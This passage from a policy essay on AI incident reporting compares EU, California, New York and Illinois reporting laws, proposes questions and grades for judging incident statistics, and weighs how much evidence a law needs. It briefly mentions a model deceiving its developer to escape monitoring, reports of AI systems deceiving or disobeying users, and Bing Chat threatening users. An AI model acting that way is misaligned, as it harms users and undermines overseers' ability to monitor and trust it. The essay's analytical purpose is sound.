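California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models and defines a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly. The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, but a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the New York act would have required reports for incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

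| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start date | Are individual reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Originally August 2026 | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 | No |
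| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027 | No |

Article 73 will have little to apply to until the EU's rules for high-risk systems take effect. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those rules to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Article 55's deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

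Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general model as the California and New York laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits could help reveal undercounting if auditors check whether a company reported the incidents in its own logs.

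None of these laws appears to have produced a public count yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, beginning in 2027. Because the state's law covers few companies and sets a high threshold, the first summary could easily contain only a handful of incidents or none. A count of zero would not show that AI did little harm in California that year.

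The harms that appear most often in hearings would rarely have to be reported. Neither California nor New York requires a report when a scammer clones a grandson's voice and takes $50,000, when a student makes a fake nude of a classmate, or when police arrest the wrong man after a faulty face match. The arrest could be reportable under Article 73, because the EU treats many police uses of facial recognition as high-risk. The scam and the fake image could fall under Article 55 only if a covered model produced them, the harm was serious enough, and the developer found out. According to Booth, the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

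All of these laws also fail to cover most near misses and the slow harms that never become a single event. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. They add that companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, so only the people affected can report them. European aviation combines compulsory reports with voluntary ones and protects people who admit honest mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar mix for AI, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. SB 53 partly adopts this by letting members of the public submit reports, but only about the same critical incidents that developers must report.

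Another California law, SB 243, may produce more useful numbers on chatbots and suicide. From July 2027, it will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will give analysts a rough measure of exposure that does not depend on news coverage or on OpenAI choosing to publish a percentage. However, they will not show how many people chatbots harmed, and they will rise if companies get better at spotting users in distress.

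## Grading the evidence and deciding what it can justify

California's first public summary of AI incidents is not due until 2027, and legislators will vote on many AI bills before it appears. Meanwhile, an analyst who has traced and checked an incident figure needs a short way to tell legislators how far they can rely on it.

We propose the questions and grades below for assessing the evidence and deciding what it can justify. No statistical body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether two analysts would give the same figure the same grade.

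### Ten questions

1. What is the figure for, and would the argument change if the true number were half or twice as large?
2. Who published it first, and how did they arrive at it?
3. What adds one to the total: an event, a victim, a file, a report or a mention of AI?
4. Where did the counters look, and which cases could they not have found there?
5. How many of the cases could be false alarms, mistaken answers or duplicates?
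6. How many separate events and people do the cases represent?
7. If the claim is about a rise, did exposure, the law, the form or the search change between the two periods?
8. Which harms would never reach this record, and is there a second source that could help estimate them?
9. Who paid for the count, and can somebody independent check it?
10. Has anyone corrected, withdrawn or replaced the figure since it came out?

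The analyst can use the answer to question 1 to decide how reliable the figure has to be, and the other answers to judge whether it meets that standard. A missing answer counts against the figure. For example, if nobody can find out where the compilers looked for incidents, the analyst should assume the number could be too high or too low.

### Four grades

The analyst grades a claim, not a bare number, because the same number can be accurate in one sentence and misleading in another.

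| Grade | What the claim needs | What it can support in a law |
|---|---|---|
| Measured with a published method | A method that outsiders can check, a count of the same harm and population as the claim, and an error too small to change the decision | All four uses: drawing attention, justifying action, setting scope or penalties, and estimating costs and benefits |
| A usable bound | A method whose errors run mainly one way, so the true number is at least, or at most, the one given | Drawing attention and justifying action; estimating costs and benefits if the bound alone settles the question |
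| Shows only that the harm exists | Documented cases, but a number that could be far too high or too low | Drawing attention, closing a gap in the law, or requiring somebody to collect better data |
| No traceable basis | No method that anybody can find | Nothing |

Amazon's reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the company's 2025 reports from AI training data as abuse material, which gives a usable minimum. If 1,000 such finds would justify a duty to screen training data, legislators don't need a better number, because anything Amazon missed would only strengthen the case. The minimum doesn't settle the question if the duty would be justified only above 10,000 finds.

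"Nothing" in the last row applies only to the figure. A legislator who stops citing an untraceable number can still act on documented cases of the same harm.

### What the grades borrow from medicine and official statistics

Panels that write medical guidelines grade their evidence separately from their advice. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organizations have endorsed the system or use it. A panel rates its certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. It also considers harms, costs and patients' preferences before making a strong or weak recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, except in special circumstances.

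Some of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating apply to AI figures almost unchanged. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that certainty is lower if the top and bottom of the likely range would probably lead to different decisions. Halving or doubling a figure also tests whether the decision would change. Certainty is also lower if researchers measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as AI-related reports in place of AI-made images. We also follow GRADE's usual practice of basing the overall rating on the weakest critical evidence.

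The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches", so we should not call our four grades a version of GRADE. But they share some of its weaknesses. BMJ Best Practice accepts that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* concedes that dividing a continuum into four categories is somewhat arbitrary, but says the simplicity and transparency justify doing so.

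The requirement for a published method comes from the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025). The Code's standards for how public bodies use figures in press releases, speeches and social media posts apply to ministers as well as statisticians. Under these standards, public bodies should publish the data behind a figure by the time they first use it, cite their sources, and avoid placing "undue certainty" on a number. The Home Office should therefore have published the basis for its figure of eight million deepfakes by the time it issued the press release in February 2026.

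### Five figures, graded

| The claim as people often make it | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People shared eight million deepfakes in 2025 | No traceable basis | The British government gave the same number as a projection early that year and has published no method |
| There were 1.5 million reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025 | Shows only that the harm exists | Amazon has retracted about 1.1 million of the reports as false alarms |
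| 98 percent of deepfakes are pornographic | Shows only that the harm exists | The analysts searched mainly deepfake and pornography sites, so the share could be too high or too low |
| There were 362 AI incidents in 2025 | A usable bound | Editors apply published rules to the cases they receive and miss an unknown number of others |
| AI systems schemed 698 times in five months | Shows only that the harm exists | Many of the cases are hard to distinguish from ordinary malfunctions |

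None of these claims gets the top grade, but more careful wording would raise the grades of some. Security Hero's figure of 98 percent of 95,820 videos comes to about 94,000, a usable minimum for the number of pornographic deepfakes online in 2023. The count of 698 would qualify as measured if the claim were only about credible public reports on X, because the researchers published their search terms and filters.

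The grade for the 362 incidents is the most debatable. The AIID's editors record plausible allegations without deciding whether they are true, so 362 is a minimum count of alleged incidents. Someone who needs a count of proven harms should give the figure the lower grade, "shows only that the harm exists".

A bill analysis could honestly print this about the abuse reports:

In 2025, NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. Amazon has since retracted about 1.1 million of them as false alarms from a scan of AI training data. According to NCMEC, over 7,000 of the others involved users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.

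The scheming figure could become:

Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers found credible posts on X about 698 incidents in which AI systems appeared to deceive or disobey their users. Some may have been ordinary malfunctions. The researchers did not measure how often AI systems behave this way.

### How much evidence should a law wait for?

Legislators often have to decide before a well-graded figure is available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations. It finds that the harm from AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that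 systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want stronger evidence before regulating AI, a position the paper disputes. Governor Gavin Newsom argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

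The best argument for waiting is that a mistaken law also does harm. Compliance costs fall on companies that have hurt nobody, and small ones may be least able to pay. Legislatures are usually slow to repeal laws that turn out to be useless. A wrong guess about the danger can also misdirect effort, as when schools fingerprinted pupils for fear of abduction by strangers, although most missing children had run away, got lost or were with a relative. And passing one bill on speculation makes it harder to reject the next bill for being speculative.

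Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in a 2024 article. They wrote that the risks behind "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, which leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how policy should respond to different conditions, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. Supporters of this approach also want governments to help generate evidence by encouraging tests before a model's release, monitoring harms afterward and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

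Casper and colleagues reply that companies control much of the evidence and have reasons not to produce it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might see the document. If a legislature waits for evidence under these conditions, companies may never volunteer it.

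They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it, often by requiring documentation and disclosure. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive limits, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list 15 process measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In February 2025, they found that only one of seven jurisdictions, the EU, had incident reporting rules in force.

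They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because by the mid-1960s researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. Ozone depletion, which they also mention, is a closer parallel to future AI risks, because scientists predicted it before they detected it.

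Casper and colleagues criticize five of the 2024 article's authors for not disclosing ties to AI companies. Several have since disclosed such ties in print. As with vendor figures, a financial interest is a reason to examine an argument closely, but it doesn't make it wrong.

Their case is weakest where it assumes that process rules impose little burden and produce good evidence. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. Reporting to NCMEC was already a legal duty with a standard form, yet an ambiguous checkbox and one company's loose threshold produced more than a million false reports. A reporting law needs a clear definition, a well-tested form and someone to audit the answers, or it will produce more figures that have to be checked against the ten questions.

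The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. The year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, encourages governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

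People still disagree about whether governments should impose costly limits on AI before the evidence arrives. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes one answer, the precautionary principle, which would make a technology's promoters justify its spread with evidence of benefits. But that evidence may be just as patchy as the evidence on risks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) favors adaptive rules that would still make sense whether AI progress slowed, continued at its current pace or sped up.

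We think the grade of evidence a law needs should depend on how much the law restricts people and how easily a legislature can undo it. Documented cases are enough to justify a reporting duty, or a ban on conduct that is wrong however rare it is, such as making a fake nude of a classmate. A rule that costs a great deal, or that bars many people from something useful, should have at least a usable bound to support it.

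### Catastrophes that have not happened

That rule is hard to apply to events that have never occurred, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. If each trial has the same chance *p* of disaster, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times without disaster before it was destroyed in 1986. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a shuttle would complete nine flights safely 87 percent of the time, and at a 10 percent risk per flight it would still do so 39 percent of the time. The nine safe flights were therefore weak evidence that the risk was 1.5 percent rather than 10 percent.

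A legislator can face the same problem. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent a year. Four years without a disaster would occur 99.6 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, and 81 percent of the time if it were 5 percent. The rule is worth its cost only at the higher risk, but four quiet years are only slight evidence for the lower one. They are also no evidence that a disaster is coming. AI systems change from year to year, so the record of older models is even weaker evidence about new ones.

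Evidence about the steps a disaster would require is more useful than a count of incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence about one of the things an attacker would need, though it does not show that an attack is likely.

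In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of risk from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate such estimates. If they are right, nobody can show that the probability is close to zero either. Their objection is still serious, because without some standard of evidence, people could justify any rule by imagining a disaster.

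Medicine allows exceptions for similar situations. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, list five situations in which a panel may reasonably make a strong recommendation on low-quality evidence. These include a life-threatening illness that a treatment might cure and a treatment with uncertain benefits that could do catastrophic harm. But panels often go beyond these exceptions. In the American heart and cancer guidelines they studied, only 66 of the 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence fitted one of the five situations. Other panels have been more careful. In the national guidelines that *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined, 55 of 78 such recommendations fitted.

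An exception for AI catastrophes should therefore come with conditions. A sponsor could list each step by which the AI system might cause the disaster, give the evidence for each step, estimate what the rule would cost, and set a date for the legislature to review it.

### Whether a law outlives its statistic

Opponents of a law sometimes argue that it must be wrong because a figure behind it was false. Their argument is strongest when the figure was the main evidence of the harm's scale and only a large harm could justify the law's burden. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld limits on where sex offenders could live partly because it thought their risk of reoffending was "frightening and high". If about 10 percent, rather than 80 percent, commit another recorded sex offense within five years, the case for restricting all of them is much weaker and needs other evidence.

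The argument fails when the law would make sense without the figure, as the Missing Children Act of 1982 did without the claim that strangers abducted 50,000 children a year. A reader can test any law by removing the number and asking whether the remaining reasons still justify this particular law at this cost. Even if they do, the mistake is a good reason to check the sponsor's other figures.

Supporters argue the opposite, that a good cause excuses a rough number. They can point out that victims of hidden harms may wait years for a proper count, and that demanding precision rewards companies that keep no records. The campaign for missing children used an inflated number, but it helped bring about the law that ordered the first national study.

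This argument is a good defense of an estimate that comes with a range and a method, but not of a guess presented as a count. When an exaggerated figure is shown to be wrong, people may stop believing in the real harm, and money may already have gone to the wrong remedy. Anyone could use the same excuse, including a company that undercounts the users its chatbot harmed because it thinks the chatbot saves lives.

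*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes issue advocates, who present evidence that narrows the choice toward the policy they favor, from honest brokers, who present evidence that widens the range of options. An advocate can fairly choose which accurate figures to emphasize, but nonpartisan staff who write a bill analysis should act as honest brokers and include the figures that support the opposing view.

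### Correcting an error

The UK Statistics Authority requires producers of official statistics to correct errors openly and "as soon as possible", and to state what changed and by how much. Producers must also challenge notable misuse of their figures or raise it with the regulator. Each department needs somebody with the authority to make these decisions. The Home Office's *Statement of compliance with the code of practice for statistics* (2026) identifies this person as its head of profession for statistics, who consults the National Statistician where appropriate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) encourages its teams to keep a log of errors found after publication.

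A British government policy, *Corrections and revisions policy for official statistics* (2025), separates corrections, which fix mistakes, from scheduled revisions, which usually add data that arrived late. The AIID's total for a past year grows mostly through late additions, which resemble revisions and don't mean the earlier total was a mistake. NCMEC's total needs a correction because Amazon retracted a million reports.

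The Code doesn't set a number of days, and no US body can make a member of Congress correct a figure. We suggest these limits, which a committee or an organization could adopt for itself:

| Who should correct | Where | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever published the figure | On the original page and in the data file, with the old number still visible | A warning within two working days; the new number as soon as it is ready |
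| A legislator or official who repeated it | In the same place, such as the press release or hearing record | Within a week, and before any vote that comes sooner |
| Committee staff | In the bill's findings and analysis | Before the next vote; if the bill has passed, in a public note to the committee |
| A news outlet | At the top of the original article and wherever the outlet promoted it | The day it confirms the error |

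The same duties apply when a figure turns out to be too low. A correction should give the old number, the new one and the reason for the change, and state whether the conclusion still holds. The publisher should also notify the officials and committees that it knows have cited the figure, because they are unlikely to revisit the original page.

When nobody can supply a better number, the publisher should withdraw the figure without replacing it, as the National Retail Federation did with its estimates for organized retail crime.
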